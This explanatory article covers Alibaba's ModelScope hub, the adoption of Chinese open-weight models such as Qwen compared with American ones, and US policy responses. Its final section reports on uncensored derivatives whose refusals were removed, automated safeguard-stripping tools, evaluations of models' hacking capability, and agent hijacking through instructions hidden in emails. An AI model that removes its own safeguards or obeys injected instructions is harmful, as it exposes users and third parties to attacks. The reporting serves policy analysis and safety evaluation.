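# ModelScope, Chinese open-weight models and the US–China AI debate

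## What is ModelScope, and how does it distribute Chinese AI models?

ModelScope (in Chinese 魔搭, or Moda) is a public website where developers publish AI models for others to download. The Chinese technology company Alibaba operates it and uses it to release its own family of models, Qwen. The site is relevant to two AI policy debates, both of which depend on what happens to a model after its developer releases it. The first is whether freely downloadable models spread dangerous capabilities that no one can recall. The second is whether the United States is losing the competition over such models to China.

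### From release to re-upload

A language model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model puts out in response to an input. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the university's DigiChina project, notes that few developers publish the data and code as well. ModelScope is a model hub, a website that stores model files and helps people find them. Its larger American counterpart is Hugging Face.

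Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 as eight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the files. When a model runs only on Alibaba's servers, the company can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Once outsiders downloaded Qwen3 and ran it on hardware Alibaba did not own, the company could neither see what people asked those copies nor switch them off. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, trained Qwen3 weights further on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1 (researchers call this distillation), and published the result in its R1 collection. The result is a derivative, meaning a model made by further training, merging or compressing an existing one, and others can download it and modify it again. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model, and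 a Ugandan non-profit built a system for 68 African languages on a Qwen model, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026).

The developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it. Alibaba could delete the original page, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. Existing copies would remain, and Apache 2.0 lets anyone who has one post it elsewhere. A stricter licence would offer only limited help. Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 models to research use, which gives it grounds to sue violators it can identify but no technical means of stopping those it can't. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks.

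Running the models still takes computing power, though. The largest ones need expensive machines, so many people will go on using the apps and interfaces that Alibaba or DeepSeek host and control. Smaller models need less computing power. The most-liked model on Hugging Face in early December 2026 was Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba had released in August. 葉 (2026) explains in *阿里巴巴開源AI模型奪冠 登頂全球開源平台排行榜* that the model's 27 billion weights are a compromise between performance and the cost of running it on one's own hardware.

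### The site and its growth

Alibaba started ModelScope in November 2022 with the China Computer Federation, a professional society. The platform was based on "Model-as-a-Service", Alibaba's phrase for offering models as services that businesses can deploy without building them. In June 2024, Alibaba launched an English version at a computer-vision conference in Seattle. Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launches English-language Version of Open-Source AI Model Hub ModelScope* (2024), an announcement on Alibaba's own news site, reported a community of over 5 million developers. China Daily's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) reported over 20 million users and more than 140,000 models in January 2026. It also described a physical centre in Hangzhou, where the city government supports the project and start-ups can rent desks.

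ModelScope belongs to Alibaba but also distributes other developers' models. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an October 2023 post by L-Squared for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported that Chinese companies seemed reluctant to contribute to hubs run by their competitors. By mid-2025 that reluctance had at least weakened. ModelScope's *魔搭社区模型速递(7.20-7.26)*, a digest of one week in July 2025, lists 1,698 models, and its highlights include releases from Alibaba's rival Tencent and from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as several new versions of Alibaba's own Qwen3.

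*中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), an essay from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), provides two more data points. The newest is a statement by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, at a conference in November 2026.

| Date | Users or developers | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2 million | over 1,000 | L-Squared |
| June 2024 | over 5 million | over 5,000 | Alizila |
| June 2025 | 16 million | 70,000 | 观察者网 |
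| January 2026 | over 20 million | over 140,000 | China Daily |
| March 2026 | 25 million | 170,000 | 观察者网 |
| November 2026 | over 33 million | no figure | Xinhua |

These numbers come from the platform itself or state media, so they deserve some suspicion. None of the sources defines a user, so the totals may well include abandoned accounts. In the same article as Tsai's 33 million figure, Xinhua also reports that China's "national-level" open-source AI communities have 11 million users in total, but does not reconcile the two figures. The growth in models is probably a better guide, since anyone can look at the model pages.

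The ratio of models to users is also odd. Hugging Face reported about 18 million developers and 3 million models in September 2026, or one model for every six developers. ModelScope's March figures give one model for roughly every 147 users. Either most of its users only download models, or the user count is overstated.

### What uploaders must do

China's main legal duties for generative AI apply to models offered to the general public, under rules in force since 15 August 2023. Output must comply with China's existing limits on online speech. According to China Policy, a research firm, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert counted 796 filed services by the end of February 2026, each of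 which must display its model's name and filing number.

On that reading, a student who posts a fine-tuned Qwen on ModelScope doesn't have to file anything, but a company that turns the same weights into a chatbot for the Chinese public does have to file. The distinction is less clear in practice because hubs also host demos that visitors can try. A draft standard, one of a set of voluntary national standards, covers technical requirements for the hubs themselves as open-source model platforms.

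Alibaba also restricts content by contract. Alibaba Cloud's *General Terms of Service* make customers promise not to use its resources to upload, store or publish certain listed kinds of information. These terms cover the cloud business as a whole and don't replace a hub's own user agreement. Because they restrict content, they work much better for speech than for model capabilities. A reader could not find forbidden text in a file of weights, even if the model might write it when prompted.

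### Publishing on a site that China blocks

Most people in mainland China cannot open Hugging Face without a virtual private network (VPN). Users first reported trouble in May 2023; access returned but failed again by 12 September. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the company acknowledged the problem that October and said it could do little against government regulations. No authority gave a reason. L-Squared thought the most likely reason was that the site offered models and demos that did not comply with the new rules, and that a second motive was to promote domestic platforms. One Beijing engineer spent weeks phoning and emailing government offices to get the site back, and wrote that training models had become almost impossible without it. The block seems to have remained in place. Users in *Hf.space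 has been blocked in China*, a Hugging Face forum thread and therefore a weak source, report that the site's demo pages have also become unreachable.

Chinese developers still publish on Hugging Face, even though China blocks it. In 2026, the start-up Zhipu (also called Z.ai) put its GLM-5.2 model on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. The China Meteorological Administration, a state agency, did the same with its Fenghe model. According to 观察者网, a Chinese lab will almost certainly post on ModelScope, but if it wants influence abroad it goes to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Companies and universities usually have lawful VPN access, so the block affects them little. It affects individual programmers more, which gives them a reason to use ModelScope. ModelScope has its own page on Hugging Face, where it talks of "joining hands" with the site.

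The two sites therefore work less as competitors than as distributors of the same models, one on each side of China's firewall. Hugging Face hosts more of the derivatives. According to the Guancha essay, ModelScope had over 34,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026, and Hugging Face had about 151,000 in August.

### Nvidia and the "shelf"

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In his announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, chief executive Huang (2026) promises that the platform will stay open to models "from every model builder" and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Guancha puts the price at more than 80 times Hugging Face's annual revenue.

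The US Justice Department is looking at Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face. Officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The questions run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 cautions in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. On 4 December 2026, Nvidia still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

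In China, the purchase fed a different complaint, stated in the title of the Guancha essay: China is winning on models, and America still holds the "shelf". The essay argues that Chinese labs make more and more of the models, while American companies own the platform where the world's developers find, compare and adapt them. It also argues that if Nvidia drove AMD's, Google's and other rival chips off the site, it would quickly destroy the neutrality it is paying for. The worry is instead about defaults, because whoever runs the hub can influence which model is easiest to deploy and which chips a new file format supports first. Similar small choices made CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, hard to leave.

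Huang's promises cover exclusion but not defaults, so they don't refute the argument. It's unclear how much this matters, because open weights can be hosted on any server. A platform owner could make Qwen harder to find, but people could still get it elsewhere. The Justice Department's concern is also narrower than Guancha's. It is asking about harm to Nvidia's competitors, while Chinese labs are mostly Nvidia's content suppliers or potential customers.

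### Why Alibaba and Beijing favour open release

Alibaba gives away models that are expensive to develop mainly to attract customers to its cloud business, the largest in China. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and hopes that people who adopt the free models will later buy computing and services. Singapore's choice of Qwen3 may bring Alibaba customers across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work through other providers, so their route to profit is less clear. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that any of these strategies will prove lucrative. Companies also release weights to earn their researchers credit from peers abroad and to keep up with competitors. Baidu, long a defender of closed models, gave in and released weights in June 2025.

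The shortage of advanced chips also encourages Chinese labs to release open models. American export controls have limited China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and Chinese labs responded by designing models that need less computing power. The largest Qwen3 model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each piece of text it processes. Releasing the weights further reduces demand on a lab's own chips, because users who download a model run it on other hardware. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see official support for open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage, one that also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for.

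The Chinese government has praised open-source AI since its 2017 national plan, and its diplomats now contrast Chinese openness with American export controls. But state policy explains less of the success of Chinese open-source AI than one might expect. The government has mostly created favourable conditions and left the subsidies to others, and DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help.

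The Stanford brief warned in December 2025 that this support might not last and that a serious incident or security threat could bring quick restrictions, though it saw no sign of imminent change. By July 2026, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, but Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that officials had decided nothing. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability". Webster takes this to mean that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them, while Cheung and Wang already see it converging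 on a tiered system, with free release for basic models and security review for advanced ones. Lab leaders said they had felt no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

If a domestic-only tier does come, Beijing could enforce it most easily on ModelScope, because the site's operator is subject to Chinese law. Beijing could not control weights that people abroad already have.

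The Stanford brief discusses Alibaba in detail but never mentions ModelScope. Its summary of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan covers open-weight models and export controls but names no hub. The passage it reprints from a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, names Alibaba and counts derivatives on Hugging Face. The brief's own download figures also come from Hugging Face, so they don't count people in China who get Qwen from ModelScope because Hugging Face won't load.

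## Have Chinese open models overtaken American ones, and how has the United States responded?

Developers now download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones and build more new models on top of them. The best Chinese open model also outperforms the best American open model. American companies still have the best models overall, but they keep those closed. Nearly all the adoption figures come from Hugging Face, so they cover Qwen and its rivals but leave out downloads from ModelScope.

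### The crossover of summer 2025

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models released since ChatGPT. They assigned each one to the United States, China or Europe according to where the organisation that released it has its headquarters. They combined four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for model files on Hugging Face | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million by March 2026 |
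| Derivatives | New derivatives on Hugging Face, by the region of the model they build on | China's share rose from 10% (November 2023) to 70% (February 2026) |
| Usage | Text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models | China's share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months |
| Performance | Users' blind votes and standard tests | China's best open model has led since late 2024 |

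Total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. In September, Qwen passed Meta's Llama family, which most developers had used until then, by 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million, almost twice Llama's total and about four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese models. Other well-known Chinese labs, such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have so few downloads by comparison that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compares their adoption to a rounding error.

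The OpenRouter ranking is quite different. DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model use there in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Almost all of Xiaomi's share came from a model it had released the month before, so these shares can change fast. They also leave out closed models, and Lambert and Brand calculated them from only the ten most-used open models each month.

Lambert also campaigns for American open models and first gathered some of this data to support that campaign. But Hugging Face's own figures support the same conclusion. In August 2026 the company reported about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Hugging Face also counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. According to Constellation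 Research, the same report found that developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January to July, so the growth did not depend only on new releases.

A separate study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, covered 851,000 models of all kinds up to August 2025. It also found China ahead, with 44.2% of downloads of popular new models against 27.9% for the United States, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

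### Why downloads are not users

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. A software team's automated tests can therefore add many downloads of the same model, while a company that copies a model to its own servers once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one.

This inflates the numbers for small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Lambert and Brand say that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything they tracked from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's report, programs fetched all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search, 1.55 billion times in seven months, about three-quarters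 of the figure for the whole Qwen family. Only 5,156 people had "liked" the model.

Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with a "relative adoption metric", which divides a model's downloads a set number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 therefore matches tenth place. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American labs can evidently still find users for a good large open model, but they have released few. DeepSeek alone accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion weights.

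The missing ModelScope data is harder to correct for. Alibaba says Qwen has passed 3 billion downloads across all platforms, but sources disagree about what period that figure covers. A China Daily article reprinted by CCPIT calls it a cumulative total, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says Qwen reached it in the past six months. The 955 million left after subtracting Hugging Face's 2.045 billion is therefore not a reliable estimate of downloads from ModelScope and smaller sites.

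If the 3 billion total is cumulative, Qwen's Hugging Face downloads from before 2026 must also be subtracted. Lambert and Brand's monthly figures imply roughly 635 to 700 million of those, which leaves about 250 to 320 million for all other sites. The remainder may be even smaller, because their list excludes some types of model. If the total instead covers six months, the other sites must have had more than 955 million downloads, because Hugging Face's figure covers about seven months and so includes some downloads from outside the period. The two estimates for other sites differ by a factor of at least three. Neither source breaks the total down by site, so ModelScope's share is unknown.

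### What researchers use

Scientific papers offer a way to measure which models researchers use without relying on download counts. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of AI models. Software then excluded papers that only mentioned a model or used one to help with the writing, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used a model in the research itself.

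Papers that used only one family of models are the most useful here, because papers that compare models tend to include all the popular ones. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of these papers in the first half of 2026, while Llama's share fell to 8.6% from 12.0% in 2025. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

Much of Qwen's rise comes from China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a lead or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The papers with no visible link used other open models, such as Llama, about twice as often as Chinese ones (18.5%). So at least in published research, Chinese open models had not overtaken other open models outside China by mid-2026.

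Papers appear months after the work, so they lag behind current habits, and Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only 39.5% of the 2026 Qwen papers. Even with these limits, the result is surprising next to the Hugging Face data, since most people in mainland China can't open that site. Automated downloads and VPN access at Chinese companies and universities may explain some of the difference.

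### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, launched the ATOM Project (for "American Truly Open Models") in August 2025, just as Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that researchers outside the big AI companies need models they can take apart and retrain. He says the United States built its lead by publishing work such as Google's Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In his account, American labs have since become more secretive while Chinese labs publish more, so research increasingly starts from Chinese models. For example, he says researchers mostly used Qwen to study a popular new method that trains models on problems with checkable answers.

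Lambert counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one, while America relied on Meta. His headline recommendation was for at least one American lab that works only on open models and has 10,000 or more leading chips, though the body of the text called for several such clusters. He thought a lab needed about that many chips to run experiments while training a large model, and that splitting them among many small projects would produce no leading model. He wanted results within 6 to 12 months, ideally with the training data and code published too.

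Lambert presented the project as a community movement, not a company or a fundraising drive, and asked supporters to sign a statement on its website. His text suggests that companies, charities and government agencies could contribute, but gives no budget.

Cost is a serious problem for the proposal. America has plenty of money for chips. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025. But it is hard to find someone who will train an expensive model and then give it away. Alibaba can hope to earn the money back through its cloud business, which an independent American lab would not have. Lambert has since put more weight on this problem, calling the long-term path "more of an economics question rather than an ability one" in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

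Losing the lead in open models may not mean losing the lead in research. American companies kept the best closed models throughout the period when China pulled ahead on open ones, and American developers can build on Chinese weights, as the coding company Cursor did for its Composer model. Lambert would reply that the benefits of open research come over five or ten years, and that nobody can fully study a model without knowing how its developer trained it. His point about training is a good argument for publishing data and code, which most Chinese labs don't do either. He may be right about the long-term benefits, but sixteen months is too short to test that claim.

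### The "two loops" argument

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, makes a broader claim about what China gains from open models. The paper comes from the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It describes two feedback loops:

- **The digital loop:** Chinese labs release open models, developers around the world adapt them, and the labs learn from the results and from each other. Better models then attract more developers.
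- **The physical loop:** Cheap open models make it easier for Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers to use AI. Their operations produce data that no one can collect from the internet, and developers use it to improve the next models.

Small, specialised models connect the two loops. For example, a manufacturer can adapt a small Qwen model to check parts on a production line without needing the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American export controls, which target the chips used to train the largest models, barely affect the physical loop.

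The evidence for the digital loop is decent but incomplete. Chinese companies build on each other's work. ByteDance's video-captioning model, which was made from a Qwen model, was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 in Luong's ranking. But this doesn't show that Qwen improved as a result. Alibaba gets no usage data when someone runs Qwen on their own machine, so it can learn only from what other people publish. American labs can read the same publications and download the same derivatives.

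There is much less evidence for the physical loop. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is modest, and the example doesn't show that the factory's data ever reached a model developer. Luong also reports serious obstacles to such transfers. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and a co-founder of Z.ai has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

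Luong also acknowledges that success with open models has not clearly brought Chinese companies more users for their applications. A RAND study found that American models received 93% of visits to language-model websites worldwide in August 2025. This suggests that download counts are a poor guide to consumer use, but it doesn't refute the physical loop, since a model inside a factory gets no web visits. The physical loop is best read as a forecast. The narrower point about export controls holds without it, because small models can run on chips that the controls were never meant to stop.

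### What the United States has done

The White House had backed open models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, shortly before Lambert launched his project. The plan treated them as important to American leadership and proposed national markets for computing power, so that researchers wouldn't depend on the big companies' chips. Lambert welcomed the change in tone but wanted actual models.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Nvidia followed with its Nemotron 3 family. Meta moved away from open releases for a while. It held back the largest Llama 4 model, and by late 2025 reports suggested that its next flagship would be closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned so much from Llama. By August 2026, however, Rai reported new open models from both Meta and Nvidia. In early December, Lambert (2026) and Brand discussed recent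 releases, including Amazon's Ergo, in *Podcast #21*.

These releases have narrowed the gap in use only slightly. From August 2025 to late March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, those of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had 14.8 million and IBM's had 8.6 million. OpenAI's have had 79 million since July 2025, about half of what Qwen gets in one good month. American open models also tend to be smaller. CCPIT reports that the largest American one in most months of 2026 had under 130 billion weights, while the largest from Chinese labs ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. According to baeke.info's summary, most American releases above 100 billion weights are built on Chinese models.

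Congress has also started to respond. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to adopting American open models, work with companies to remove them, and publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries" that cover cost, performance and security risks. The summary in Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) doesn't mention the money for chips and training that the ATOM Project asked for. The bill might help American models find users, but it wouldn't fund the development of better ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, described the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington.

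The goal has support in the administration and Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the country needed more open-source models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that America had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open models a national priority, partly because users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

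### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to reach scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. By this measure, China's best open model leads America's by about twelve weeks, and American closed models lead both.

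Most other estimates of the gap between open and closed models are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Hedlin cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

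The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that are already online, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks.

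## Does the spread of Qwen and other Chinese weights make misuse more likely?

The spread of Chinese open-weight models probably makes misuse more likely, but the strongest evidence concerns models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, not Qwen. Qwen matters mainly because it and Meta's Llama are the two most common starting points for uncensored models, which are derivatives altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Without Qwen, Western open models could meet much of that demand. Chinese labs make more of a difference among the most capable open models, where their best is ahead of any American one.

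### The proliferation argument

Proliferation here means the spread of a capability to people whom its developer can no longer supervise or cut off. The argument that open weights cause it has four steps:

1. A developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them.
2. Those people can remove the model's safeguards.
3. They can share the altered model, and its copies multiply until no single takedown makes much difference.
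4. Open models keep getting more capable. Sooner or later one will be able to help with serious harm, and anyone will be able to get it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that releasing the weights of a dangerously capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This argument depends mostly on what the models can do, because losing control of a model that can't do much harm is no great problem.

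Developers cannot recall open weights once they are released, and this is as true of Meta's Llama as of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese weights in particular make misuse more likely only if they offer something attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

### Removing safeguards

Someone who downloads the weights is not monitored by the developer and faces only the refusals trained into the model. CAISI notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run the model themselves can get around those refusals too.

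Attackers may have few safeguards to remove before using these models for cyberattacks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then set ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none. The model also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, and none of SaferAI's biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

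Models that refuse fewer requests also help defenders, because security teams do many of the same things as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated a breach, an American model refused to help, so the company used a Chinese one. AISI adds that an organisation can run an open model without sending any data to the developer, which is useful when the data describes a break-in.

The risk of biological misuse is harder to judge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

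### How many uncensored models build on Qwen?

The best count of uncensored models comes from the AI security company 10a Labs. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. After sorting the results with GPT-5, they counted 12,360 repositories (pages that hold a model's or dataset's files), including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies.

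Western models underlie 57% of the total and Chinese models 38%. Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese share and Llama 52% of the Western share, so each underlies about 30% of the total. But the Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%.

That rise is smaller than the rise in Chinese derivatives of all kinds, which Lambert and Brand put at 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. Qwen also had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models by August 2026, but only about as many uncensored versions as Llama by March. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and Llama had a head start, but it suggests that people uncensor Qwen no more often than its popularity would predict. Garcia and colleagues similarly think that people choose Qwen because it is common rather than because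 it is Chinese.

The study supports the claim that copies multiply. Other users repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, usually into formats that run on ordinary computers. Software that automates the removal of safeguards came out in late 2025, and the number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

But a few accounts do most of the copying, and three posted 52% of the compressed copies. A hub that acted against such accounts could make uncensored models harder to find, at least for a while. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They say copies of its 936 uploads remain elsewhere, but they don't say how many of the uploads survived.

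More uploads don't necessarily mean more misuse. Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that developers had built them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications started to climb in mid-2025, months before the jump in uploads. The researchers think it climbed because the models had become easier to install.

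One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, and at least two of its versions build on models from the French company Mistral. Only 109 applications use models from a producer that works mostly with Chinese models, although those applications are more popular with GitHub users. Qwen's share of the applications may therefore be smaller than its share of the uploads.

All of these figures are uncertain because one AI model did the sorting and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgments. Finding an application on GitHub also does not show that anyone used it in an attack, and the study has no data on victims.

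Garcia and colleagues did not survey ModelScope, so it's unclear how many uncensored models the site hosts. Its 34,000 or so Qwen derivatives may well include some. Alibaba has a reason to remove uncensored models that Hugging Face lacks, since a model that never refuses may also write political text that China bans. Removing them would make little difference abroad, where people can use Hugging Face, but it would matter more in mainland China, where most people have no access to that site.

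### What the most capable models can do

Government testers and independent researchers have measured hacking skills more closely than any other dangerous capability. The table compares Z.ai's open models with the best closed ones, using results from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Open model | Closed model or date it matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
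| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer gap, but it used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The gap in general ability can be different. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models overall, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

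None of these results is for a Qwen model. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because it thought they were the two open models most likely to lead in hacking, and it evidently did not see popularity as a reason to test Qwen too.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

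*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a gap of several months between Chinese and American models should give little comfort. It argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. If a model can run a cyber campaign on its own, it is a threat whether or not an American model could do it better.

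A recent experiment supports this view. Software developers often publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Better closed models may help Firefox's developers find flaws first, but users remain exposed until they get the update.

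Other parts of the CNAS report have less to do with downloadable weights. The report covers seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, but its most striking figure is about DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a 2025 CAISI evaluation of hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in, say, an email that an AI agent reads. Hijacking endangers the people who use the model, and a high rate doesn't mean the model is better at helping criminals. CNAS also worries about the Chinese government's own use of AI, but Beijing could use these models even if the labs never published them.

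### Capabilities copied from closed models

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one reason the gap may stay short. Six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have distilled American models on an industrial scale and against the American companies' terms, according to a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen.

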